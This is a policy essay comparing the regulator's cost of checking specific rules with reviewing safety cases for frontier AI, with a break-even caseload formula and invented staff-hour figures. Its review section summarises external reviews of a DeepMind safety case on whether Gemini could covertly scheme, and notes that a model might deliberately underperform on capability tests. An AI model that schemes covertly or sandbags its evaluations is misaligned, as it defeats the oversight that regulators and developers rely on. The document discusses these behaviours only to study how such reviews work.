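# What it costs regulators to check specific rules and to review safety cases

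## What a regulator does when it checks a rule and when it reviews a safety case

Regulators of dangerous technologies have two broad ways of finding out whether a company is acting safely. They can write specific rules and check that the company followed them, or they can require the company to argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe enough, and then judge the argument. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. American laboratories that handle pathogens follow written containment rules, which even cover where to put handwashing sinks (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). British nuclear sites submit safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginnings of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

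Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest that specific rules cost a regulator more to write and less to check, and that the reverse is true of safety cases. Whether that is right depends on what the regulator's staff do under each method.

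### Rules, principles and safety cases

A specific rule has content that the regulator fixes in advance, so that a checker mainly has to find out what the developer did. A principle states an aim, and somebody settles what it means for a given case when that case comes up. Schuett and colleagues use driving to show the difference. A motorway limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule, and a speed camera can enforce it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a camera is no help with it. (Legal scholars often call a principle a "standard". Engineers use that word for a detailed technical specification, which is nearly the opposite.)

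A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It is usually used with a principle, which means that the law sets an aim and the company uses the safety case to show that it has met that aim. The company bears the burden of proof because the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March to anyone with a free online account. A specific rule might require the developer to run test protocol P and file the results within 15 days. If the law instead requires the developer to show that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, the developer has to write a safety case, which has four parts in the scheme of Buhl and colleagues.

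The scope specifies which model the argument covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. In the paper's sketch, the scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and the developer must write a new case once improvements go beyond that. The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. One such argument is that the model is too weak to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the system, expert surveys and forecasts.

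A developer could submit the results of protocol P under either law. The rule requires only that the developer file them. In a safety case, they are one piece of evidence, and the developer must also explain why a low score on P means the release is safe.

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI literature, including the work of Buhl and colleagues, uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. They point out that a safety case in aerospace or nuclear power begins with the design and continues until decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases are mostly written to defend a finished model at release. Buhl and colleagues do describe a living document, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. It still affects the cost of review, because a regulator that takes Feakins and colleagues' view will read drafts before the developer has finished training the model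 and will still be reading after release.

### Checking the rule

An official first obtains the record, here the developer's filing and its date. If nothing arrived by 16 March, the check is nearly complete. Otherwise, the official compares the record with the text of the rule to see whether the developer ran all of protocol P and whether it tested the model it released or an earlier version. Schuett and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as mostly mechanical, with few exceptions and little flexibility.

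Then the official records a finding. If the finding is bad, someone has to follow it up, which adds work. When inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspects offshore oil and gas installations, raise an issue in a letter, the initial target for closing it is 56 days: 28 for the operator to respond and 28 for the inspectors to assess the response.

The official never has to decide whether the test results are reassuring. If the model scored alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge and the developer filed that result on day 12, the developer complied. Stopping the release would require a different rule that sets a pass mark.

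This mechanical check is cheap partly because the official accepts the record as true. It can become expensive if the wording leaves a gap. For example, if the developer adjusted the model slightly after testing it, somebody must judge whether it is still the same model. The check can also become expensive if the official suspects that the filed results are false and has to run protocol P again. That takes access to the model, computing power and people who know how to run the tests, which are much the same resources that a reviewer of safety cases needs.

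### Reviewing the safety case

British industrial regulators have written down how they do this, and outside groups have recently tried it on the arguments of real AI developers.

Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, advises inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to work out what a good submission should contain before they read the document closely. The most serious faults are often omissions, which a reader who simply follows the text will not notice. The offshore procedure in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets aside days 2 to 15 for an initial review, after which the regulator can send back a case with little prospect of acceptance, so even these cases take some staff time.

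The reviewer next checks whether the subclaims, if all true, would establish the conclusion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* for an argument that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini fell short on one or the other.

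The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a bad software deployment in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If one accepted change under ordinary oversight can cause harm on that scale, the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth is doubtful, and better test scores for Gemini would not change that.

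Judging the evidence is a separate task. Barrett and colleagues asked of each item whether they would expect to see it more if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, for a claim C and evidence E, the reviewer wants the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

to be well above 1. Take the invented model again, and suppose that it fails every task in protocol P. A harmless model would do that. But so might a dangerous one, if the tasks were too narrow or if the model deliberately underperformed. The ratio is then close to 1 and the impressive-looking result proves little. Barrett and colleagues declined to report numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. In words, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in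 real use.

Unlike an official checking a filing date, someone reviewing a safety case may also agree with its conclusion but find its evidence inadequate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could give to the crucial question was a chance below 50%, which covers both a 1% risk and a 49% risk. In its short summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

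Dallas tells inspectors that they can seldom assess a whole submission and seldom need to. He recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow area and follows it all the way down through the references. An inspector who is short of time may examine fewer areas but should examine each one just as deeply. For an AI model, Buhl and colleagues expect the reviewer to reproduce selected capability tests. In the invented case, the reviewer might rerun three of the tests in protocol P on the released model and trace one claim back to the raw data.

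This work raises questions that the developer has to answer. In an earlier review for Anthropic, METR received responses to more than two dozen questions. The later review, on a single section of a report, began on 6 March 2026. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its finished reviews on 27 April. Reviewers also need to check the answers. Dallas warns inspectors to insist on documents rather than take someone's word in a meeting on a point central to the case.

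Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which added to their work. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on one round of review, or about four person-months in total. They spent part of that time reconstructing things the published case left out, such as a description of the system and an account of how it might cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

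After the assessment, the regulator must decide whether to accept the safety case. HSE gives the decision to a named official who receives a recommendation from the assessors, by day 90 for offshore installations that do not produce oil or gas and by day 180 for those that do. It has separate procedures for differences of professional judgement and for "finely balanced" decisions, which suggests that both occur. At ONR, outside contractors may contribute technical work but only the regulator may decide, so it still needs staff who can weigh the argument.

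The regulator may have to revisit its decision when the model changes. Suppose that in June the developer lets its model browse the web and run code. Under the rule, the official checks whether the text requires running protocol P again after such a change. If it doesn't, the official has nothing more to check. Under the safety case, a claim about what the model cannot do may no longer be true, so the reviewer has to reopen it. HSE puts material changes through the same steps on a 90-day timetable, though its assessors need not reassess what they have already accepted. This saves less work when the change affects every part of the argument, as a jump in a model's abilities might.

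### Who pays for what

Set-up cost is what the regulator spends on writing requirements and guidance and keeping them up to date. For the rule, officials have to design or choose protocol P and make sure it is worth running. For the safety case, they have to define unacceptable risk and explain what makes an argument adequate.

Updating is a recurring cost and should be counted separately. Schuett and colleagues expect rules for new technologies to need more frequent revision than principles do. But guidance on judging safety cases also needs updating. ONR issued its assessment guide in December 2022 and scheduled the next major review for November 2027. The regulator pays most of this cost, although standards bodies can take over some of the detailed drafting.

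Verification cost is what the regulator spends on deciding whether one developer, site or system complies. It grows with the caseload, the number of checks or reviews the regulator must complete in a year, including repeats after changes. It is also the easiest cost to shift to others. A regulator can charge developers for its time (cost recovery) or rely on a third-party auditor, a body outside both the developer and the regulator. Buhl and colleagues suggest that third parties could supply evidence, advise on particular questions or review the entire case, and that a developer could commission such a review itself.

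Wrong decisions mostly harm people outside the regulator. The public is harmed when a dangerous model passes, and developers and their customers are harmed when a safe one is delayed. The two methods also introduce mistakes at different times. A badly drafted rule can cover conduct that needs no regulation or miss conduct that does, and every correct check then repeats the drafter's error. Schuett and colleagues write that principles usually avoid both faults. That is true of their wording, but a reviewer can still accept a bad argument when assessing a safety case. Counting staff hours will not reveal either kind of mistake.

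### The claim as Buhl and colleagues make it

Buhl and colleagues compare specific rules with safety cases in a table that has one row on "Cost for regulator". They write that compliance with specific rules is easier to verify because it is "typically relatively clear-cut if a rule has been followed or not", but that developing the rules and keeping them current "may be more resource-intensive". They describe verifying safety cases as "resource-intensive" for regulators because it requires "a bespoke and subjective review", but write that "set-up costs might be lower" because describing what an adequate safety case looks like might be easier than writing specific rules.

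They qualify the difference in verification only with "typically", but every claim about set-up with "may" or "might". They list the row among the factors that could count for or against safety cases, so they are not claiming that either method is cheaper overall. If the claims about verification and set-up both hold, the two methods cost the regulator the same in total at some yearly number of cases, the break-even caseload, but the row gives no figures or other information for estimating it.

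Schuett and colleagues similarly say that, in general, rules are often cheaper to enforce than principles, mainly because officials avoid case-by-case decisions. This is not independent support, because the two papers share three authors and Buhl and colleagues cite the Schuett paper as one basis for their table.

### Between the two ends

The table compares two extremes, and most real requirements lie between them. Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum and place each requirement on it separately, so one law can set an exact filing deadline and leave "safe" almost undefined. Requirements can also become more or less specific over time. From the 1990s the US nuclear regulator shifted away from detailed rules, which had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and which many considered too burdensome. Buhl and colleagues imagine the opposite shift in AI, with regulators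 using safety cases to identify good practice and then writing it into rules for later models of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues object to a related proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because they see flexibility as the reason for having safety cases.

Between specific rules and safety cases, a common form is the management-based rule, which requires a firm to make and follow its own safety plan. Most of the conditions in British nuclear licences are somewhat similar in that they set goals and leave the specific arrangements to the licensee, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*. In the invented example, the law might require the developer to write a testing plan for its model and carry it out. An official can confirm in minutes that a plan exists. Comparing the plan with the developer's test logs takes longer, but the official is still checking a record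 against a text, even though the developer wrote the text. Deciding whether the plan was any good takes the same kind of judgement as reviewing a safety case. A regulator could stop after any of these steps, and its costs would differ greatly depending on which.

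## The case for specific rules: expensive to write, cheap to check

The idea that specific rules repay their high set-up cost long predates the debate over AI. It comes from the economic analysis of law, which studies what laws cost and how they change behaviour. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create than standards (his term for principles), while standards cost people more to interpret before they act and cost officials more to apply afterwards.

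### Deciding once or deciding every time

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a later encyclopedia entry, explains the argument with the example of hazardous substances. A law can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide later which ones those are. Whoever writes the list has to pay for studies and set safe thresholds before the law takes effect, after which anyone can look a chemical up. The vaguer law avoids that expense at first, but when a factory releases a doubtful chemical, the court has to carry out the inquiry itself, and it may have to do so again for the next factory.

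A specific rule is worth its extra cost when the same situation keeps coming up, because that cost arises once, in drafting, while the savings recur with every use. Kaplow would tell dry cleaners exactly how to dispose of their fluids, because there are many dry cleaners, most are too small to study the matter themselves, and officials would otherwise repeat the same inquiry in case after case. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the studies needed to write a rule may not be worth their cost, since the question may never arise.

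Kaplow doubts that principles often lead to more careful judgement than specific rules, even though the person applying a principle may consider anything relevant. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions a series of expert studies. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw finer distinctions than a jury would if asked an open question. It makes much more sense to spend heavily on a rule that will govern thousands of cases than on a decision that affects one. This argument is weaker for dangerous technologies, because a single wrong decision about a nuclear plant could do enough damage to justify a long review, even if nobody relied on that review again.

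The wording of the law also matters less than how well people can predict its application. Kaplow treats a law that says only "hazardous" as practically a rule if everyone knows that a court will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. By the same reasoning, a regulator that publishes the exact tests it will accept in a safety case has moved some way towards specific rules, spending more on set-up to shorten each review.

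A regulator that starts with a principle may end up with rules anyway. When a tribunal decides a case and announces that later cases will follow the decision, it turns part of the principle into a rule. Kaplow asks why the authorities should wait for that, since they pay for the drafting eventually and everyone goes without the guidance until then. Waiting is worthwhile if the authorities learn something from the early cases. But tribunals often set precedents knowing little more than they did at the start, and they might have learned more from a commissioned study than from the few disputes that happened to arrive.

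That is a problem for the path Buhl and colleagues imagine for AI, in which regulators find good practice in safety cases and later write it into rules. A supporter of specific rules would ask regulators to commission the research now. The best reply is probably that developers hold much of the relevant information, such as internal test results, and an outside study might not get it.

### When a precise rule fits badly

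Kaplow acknowledges that Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) had already made a number of these points. Diver's list of the costs and savings of precision is loosely based on Ehrlich and Posner's.

Diver says writing a rule costs money in two ways. Officials have to find out what the rule would do, and everyone with a say has to agree to it. Agreement gets harder as the text gets more exact, because exact text makes it obvious who loses. Diver, citing Ehrlich and Posner, expects legislatures and commissions with many members to prefer vague phrases for this reason. A parliament that writes "unacceptable risk" into an AI law avoids an argument about numbers, but the regulator then has to have that argument, perhaps separately with each developer.

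Once an exact rule exists, people ask officials for fewer interpretations, break the rule less often, and have less to dispute when they do break it. So officials handle fewer cases and finish each one sooner.

Diver then uses airline pilots' retirement to show how these savings can disappear. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the accidents they might cause would cost society more than finding and training their replacements. The regulator could ground everyone at 60, as the US rule did when Diver was writing. It could ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish long tables of combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and ground any pilot who matches one.

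Diver compares these texts on three qualities. A text is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the policy's intended outcomes. The age limit is highly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but two officials could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately and leave little room for opinion, but applying them takes effort.

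A rule can therefore be precise and still fit its purpose badly, which takes up the regulator's time. Healthy pilots of 61 will ask for exemptions. Diver expects supporters of the age limit to spend their days defending it and perhaps eventually concede some exceptions. Handling those requests would use many of the same resources as judging each pilot's risk. Good exemptions are also hard to write. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots who can lift a certain weight and run five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying.

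For AI, this problem would arise if a rule required every developer to run test protocol P, but P made no sense for some developers' models. Those developers would ask to run something else, and an official would have to decide whether the substitute was good enough, which is a small safety-case review.

Diver also had some evidence that agencies with many cases choose exact rules. Of four federal agencies whose penalties Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting fines. But four agencies is a small sample, and their choices show what officials preferred, which may differ from what cost least.

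The argument for specific rules is weaker for licences. Agencies tend to write vaguer criteria for granting a licence than for forbidding an act, and Diver's analysis supports this. Officials granting a licence have to predict future conduct, often in a large and complicated matter such as a new competitor entering a market, and these decisions are fairly rare. Driving licences are different because officials issue so many of them and each one matters little to society. Kaplow agrees that the analysis changes for licences, since the decision comes before the conduct whether the law contains a rule or a principle. The remaining advantage of a specific rule is that regulators can answer a question once for a whole class of cases. Approving a frontier model before release looks much more like admitting a competitor to a market than like issuing a driving licence, so the theory supports specific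 rules less strongly there than for the yearly filing of incident reports.

Diver's analysis also gives some support to the idea that safety cases are cheap to set up. Much of what a safety-case regulator writes is guidance for its own reviewers. Diver argues that an agency can leave such guidance looser than its rules for the public, because it selects, trains and supervises the people who read it. But selecting and training them also costs money, which a full account of set-up costs would have to include.

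### The break-even caseload

The trade-off between set-up and verification fits into a short formula. For either method, the regulator's total cost over the life of a text is

total cost = S + T(u + n·v)

where S is the set-up cost, T is the number of years the text lasts, u is the yearly cost of updating it, n is the number of cases a year and v is the verification cost per case. The two methods cost the same when

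S_rule + T(u_rule + n·v_rule) = S_case + T(u_case + n·v_case)

Dividing by T and collecting the terms in n gives

n(v_case − v_rule) = (S_rule − S_case)/T + (u_rule − u_case)

and so the break-even caseload is

n* = [(S_rule − S_case)/T + (u_rule − u_case)] / (v_case − v_rule)

The numerator is the extra amount the regulator spends each year to have specific rules, and the denominator is the amount it saves on each case. Specific rules cost the regulator less if it has more than n* cases a year.

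Some invented figures show how this works. Say that a set of specific rules takes 20,000 staff hours to write and 2,000 hours a year to update, and that guidance on safety cases takes 5,000 hours to write and 500 a year to update. Checking one developer against the rules takes 20 hours, and reviewing one safety case takes 600. Both texts last five years. Then

n* = (15,000/5 + 1,500) / 580 = 4,500 / 580 ≈ 7.8

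or about 8 cases a year. These are the five-year totals for several caseloads:

| Cases a year | Specific rules (hours) | Safety cases (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,300 | 16,500 |
| 8 | 30,800 | 31,500 |
| 20 | 32,000 | 67,500 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 157,500 |

Specific rules take the regulator about the same number of hours whatever the caseload, because almost all of the work is drafting and updating. The hours spent on safety cases rise almost in proportion to the caseload. With 3 cases a year, the regulator would waste almost 14,000 hours by choosing rules, and with 50 it would waste more than 120,000 by choosing safety cases. A regulator that doesn't know how many cases to expect therefore risks wasting more time by choosing safety cases, which may be the best practical argument for rules.

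The result depends heavily on the length of a review. If a review takes 300 hours instead of 600, the break-even caseload rises to about 16. Exemptions of the kind Diver describes have a similar effect. Suppose half of all developers ask for one and each request takes 600 hours, as much as a full review. Checking the rule then takes an average of 20 + 300 = 320 hours per case, the saving falls to 280 hours, and the break-even caseload is again about 16. If nearly every developer asked for an exemption, the rule would save no checking time and would never make up for the time spent setting it up.

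Buhl and colleagues say only that safety cases "might" cost less to set up. If safety cases cost no less to set up or update than specific rules, the formula also implies that specific rules would be cheaper at any caseload, as long as they remained cheaper to check.

Kaplow would object that counting only the regulator's hours makes rules look worse than they are. Kaplow argues that what matters is how often people do the thing the law governs, which may be far more often than officials handle a case. A clear rule can lead many people to comply with little effort and without official review, and v includes none of that benefit. If the formula included developers' hours, and if writing a safety case took a developer longer than following the rules, the break-even caseload would fall. Kaplow also notes, citing Diver, that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of private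 parties. A regulator with few cases might then choose safety cases to save its own budget, even where rules would cost less overall.

These wider costs are hard to estimate. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) lists what a legislature would have to consider, including the cost of all enforcement proceedings after informed parties had taken the precautions that suited them best. The legislature would also have to judge whether people would pay for legal advice in advance. They might do so under a rule, which a lawyer can look up, but not under a principle, which requires the lawyer to study earlier decisions and guess. The regulator's own hours are easier to estimate because some regulators record and bill them.

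### How long the text lasts

The five-year lifetime is generous for AI. If both texts last only one year, the regulator has to recover the whole 15,000-hour difference in set-up within that year:

n* = (15,000 + 1,500) / 580 ≈ 28

The break-even caseload is more than three times as high, even though the cost of each case hasn't changed. The argument for specific rules is therefore weaker when a technology quickly makes its regulations obsolete, and much weaker if there are also few developers.

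The calculation assumes that rules and guidance go out of date together, but rules may go out of date sooner. A test protocol could become useless when models gain a new capability, while a page explaining what counts as a good argument stays valid. If the rules last one year and the guidance on safety cases still lasts five, the regulator spends 20,000 hours a year writing rules and the equivalent of 1,000 writing guidance, and the break-even caseload is about 35. But a whole set of rules rarely expires at once. A 15-day filing deadline would survive almost any advance in AI, and a regulator that replaced only the outdated parts would spend less than 20,000 hours a year.

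Kaplow argues more generally that a rule is less valuable if it may be revised, but that people still benefit from its guidance in the meantime. Governments often revise tax and environmental rules, yet they keep writing detailed ones. Principles don't avoid the problem of change either, since officials may start applying the same words differently, and people then have to guess how.

In the invented example, the regulator needs about 26 cases to recover the extra set-up cost (15,000 / 580), plus about 2.6 for each year of extra updating. The total over the text's life is 39 cases if it lasts five years and 28 if it lasts one. Fast change shortens that life, but it can also bring more cases, because developers release and modify their models more often.

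Rapid progress does not automatically favour safety cases. If five developers each release one model a year and the texts last five years, the regulator handles 25 cases. That is fewer than the 39 needed for specific rules to take less time, and safety cases take 22,500 hours against 30,500 for rules. If the same developers each release six models a year and the texts last only one year, the regulator handles 30 cases, slightly more than the 28 needed, and rules take 22,600 hours against 23,500 for safety cases.

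The example treats each of the six reviews as if it started from nothing, but a reviewer who had accepted most of the argument for the previous model would probably need far fewer than 600 hours for the next one. If reviews averaged 300 hours, the safety cases would take 14,500 hours, which would again clearly be less time. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much of an old safety case still holds for a new model.

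### When only the firm knows its costs

In Kaplow's analysis, either the lawmaker or the parties can pay the cost of finding the right requirement. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) consider what happens when only the firms know how much a safety measure would cost them. The regulator needs this information to set a sensible requirement, but firms may have reason to hide it.

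Their example is the amount of capital that banks must hold as a cushion against losses. Put invented numbers on it. A larger cushion at one bank is worth 10 to the public. It costs some banks 4 and others 20, and the regulator cannot tell which are which. It also has to set the same requirement for all of them. With a rule, it has to decide in advance, so it should require the larger cushion only if the average cost is below 10. If p is the share of low-cost banks, this means

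4p + 20(1 − p) < 10

which holds when p is above 5/8. If the regulator guesses p wrongly, the rule is wrong too, however well its staff have drafted it.

With a principle such as "take due care", the banks act first. The regulator sees how much capital they have chosen, learns something about their costs and then sets the requirement. This can produce a better requirement, especially when the regulator knew little at the start. But some banks will have wasted money by holding too much capital, and others will have held too little and must pay extra to catch up.

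Learning from what firms do also works much better when there are many small ones. No small bank can shift the regulator's estimate, so none gains by posing as a high-cost bank, but a single large bank can gain a lot. Suppose a larger capital cushion is worth 10 and costs the large bank 4 to build at the start, but 7 more if it adds the capital later. If the bank starts with a small cushion, a larger one would then cost 11, so the regulator no longer has good reason to insist on it, and the bank knew this when it chose. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the regulator would do better in such a situation to set a rule first, because firms cannot influence a rule by posing as high-cost.

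For frontier AI, this argument for specific rules does not depend on a large caseload. With only a few large developers, the regulator has few cases, which favours safety cases in the cost formula. But those developers are also big enough to influence what the regulator comes to regard as reasonable. A developer could build a model without some safeguard, then argue in its safety case that adding it now would be far too expensive.

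The argument has limits. In the model, one requirement applies to every firm, but a reviewer can accept one safeguard from one developer and require a different one from another. The danger also shrinks if the regulator sees the safety case while the developer can still change the design cheaply, as Feakins and colleagues think it should. Kotowski and colleagues deliberately leave out the costs of gathering information and of enforcement. Their result is about the quality of the final requirement, so it changes what the regulator gets for its hours but not the break-even caseload.

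### When the regulator cannot check everything

The cost formula assumes that the regulator completes every check, but many regulators don't because their enforcement resources are limited. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, describes the familiar result on the roads, where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour and drivers go 74.

*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert 2021, revised November 2025) examines what people learn from a violation that goes unpunished. A driver who passes the police at 74 where the limit is 65 knows that they saw a violation and let it go. The driver can reasonably conclude that the police lack the time to stop people at that speed, and will drive at 74 again. If the law requires only a reasonable speed, the driver can't tell whether the police were too busy or thought 74 was reasonable on an empty road, and may slow down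 to be safe.

Failing to enforce a rule therefore exposes a weak regulator more clearly than failing to enforce a principle does. Almendares and Gilbert show that switching from rules to principles can increase compliance, because it hides how little the state is able to do. They find this even though they accept the usual view that principles cost more to enforce, which would suggest that the switch reduces compliance. An earlier paper on inspections, *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2013), shows similarly that when firms can only estimate how good a regulator is at auditing, a weak regulator can imitate a strong one and still get firms to comply.

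A failure to enforce might be easier to see under specific rules than under principles, which is a real advantage of principles for a regulator with too few staff. But a regulator is also more likely to be short of staff if it has chosen principles. With the invented figures, a regulator that faces 20 cases a year and has 1,200 hours for verification could check all 20 against specific rules in 400 hours, but could review only two safety cases in the time it has. In this example, the regulator using specific rules would check every case, so it would have no failure to enforce.

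A regulator also finds it harder to hide its weakness when developers need permission before they can release a model. A developer whose safety case has sat unread for six months can tell that the regulator is busy, whereas a driver never finds out whether anyone was looking. The uncertainty that Almendares and Gilbert describe would return if the regulator met its deadlines by reading less of each case, because a developer whose case was accepted wouldn't know whether the reviewers were convinced or had run out of time to look for flaws.

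## The case for safety cases: few developers, and rules that are hard to write

A supporter of safety cases can accept most of what Kaplow and Diver say about rules and still doubt that rules for frontier AI would be worth the cost of drafting. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and experts disagree about which precautions work. On this view, a regulator should accept expensive reviews because it will do few of them and because any rule it wrote instead might be wrong.

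Buhl and colleagues list six conditions under which safety cases are preferable to precise rules. They conclude that frontier AI meets these conditions well enough for regulators to use safety cases when judging whether a release poses unacceptable risk. Only some of the conditions affect how much the regulator spends, while the others are reasons to think the spending is worthwhile.

### The six conditions

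Rules are hard to write when experts have little confidence about which precise actions would make a system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues think this is likely for frontier AI because the systems are new, change quickly, have many uses, lack standard designs and work in ways that nobody fully understands. This raises the regulator's set-up cost, because the regulator would have to pay for research into whether test protocol P detects dangerous models before putting P into a rule. The research might fail, leaving a rule that is cheap to check but does little for safety.

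Rules can also be hard to change, so outdated ones keep poor practices in place. A slow revision procedure makes each update more expensive for the regulator. But if the procedure is so slow that officials stop revising the rules, the regulator spends nothing on updates, which looks like a saving in its own accounts even though the public is left with outdated rules.

Developers are likely to be better informed than regulators. Buhl and colleagues note that although several governments have set up AI safety institutes, most of the expertise is still in the companies, which also learn about new models earlier. Some of their know-how would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. This gap makes rules more expensive to write, because officials have to acquire knowledge that developers already have. It also makes safety cases more expensive to review, because a reviewer who knows less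 than the developer takes longer to find the weak point in an argument. So the gap favours safety cases on cost only if judging a developer's work takes much less knowledge than prescribing it.

Buhl and colleagues use high risk to justify imposing higher costs on developers, though they call this condition only "possible" because experts disagree about the danger. The same reasoning could justify higher costs for the regulator, but high risk does not make reviews cheaper. If anything, it lengthens them, because reviewers need to be more confident before they accept a case.

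The small number of developers is the only one of the six factors for which Buhl and colleagues mention the regulator's enforcement cost. They expect this cost to be lower, and reviews to be faster and more thorough, when few developers are covered. They are unsure whether the number will stay small. A few developers can also produce many safety cases. Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, describe railway signalling projects in which any change to the approved system invalidates the safety case unless assessment and approval start again. A regulator that treated AI models this strictly could have a heavy caseload from only three companies.

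The last condition is that developers can bear the cost, including the expense of not knowing in advance what the regulator will accept. Their ability to pay helps the regulator's budget only if the law lets the regulator charge for its time. Rich developers can also submit more than reviewers have time to read. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*.

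On cost alone, then, the argument rests mainly on rules being hard to write and keep current, and on there being few cases.

### When the regulator needs its staff

Buhl and colleagues leave the regulator's own capacity off their list. They explain in a footnote that it doesn't clearly favour either method, because rules seem to take more capacity to write and principles seem to take more to enforce.

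This difference in timing matters to a new regulator. In the invented example, the rules took 20,000 hours to write, the guidance on safety cases took 5,000, and each review took 600. Suppose the regulator has ten specialists who each work 1,500 hours a year. Writing the rules would take them 16 months, during which they would have nothing to check developers against. They could write the guidance in four months and then do about 24 reviews a year.

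A regulator can borrow specialists to draft rules and send them back afterwards, but it has to keep reviewers for as long as developers submit safety cases. Buhl and colleagues expect that the regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them from industry.

They also suggest starting more gently, by requiring developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator the power to block a release. A provisional body could give feedback on the cases and gain the power to decide later. That would let the regulator practise on as many cases as it could manage, and limit its early costs. The drawback is that a developer with a bad safety case could release its model anyway.

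### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues made a fuller proposal along these lines in 2024. They recommended that policymakers start with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators learn more.

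The proposal includes some rules from the start. Schuett and colleagues went through nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023 and asked how specific a requirement for each could be. They thought reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know. They thought security requirements could be moderately specific, because national security experts already know a lot that applies to AI. They thought requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because the science was immature and detailed requirements would quickly become obsolete. The regulator would therefore have no rule like protocol P for this testing, which is probably where it would most want one.

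Close oversight makes the proposal expensive. Regulators would need powers to investigate developers and correct their practices. They might require a safety case before each release, and some might keep staff permanently in developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues want outside bodies to help, but think regulators should eventually be able to judge a safety case without them. Anderljung, an author of both 2024 papers, has since co-written *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on outside assessment cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

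Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions and say that more rules might be preferable if any of them is contested. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators can nevertheless assess companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

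American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and later moved towards principles, rather than the reverse. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry. That is a good reason to begin with principles, but it also means we can't tell from the nuclear example whether a regulator that does so will learn enough to write good rules.

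### Is judging easier than prescribing?

The proposal depends most on the assumption that regulators can assess practices they could not have specified. Schuett and colleagues write that assessing is "significantly easier", but cite no evidence for this.

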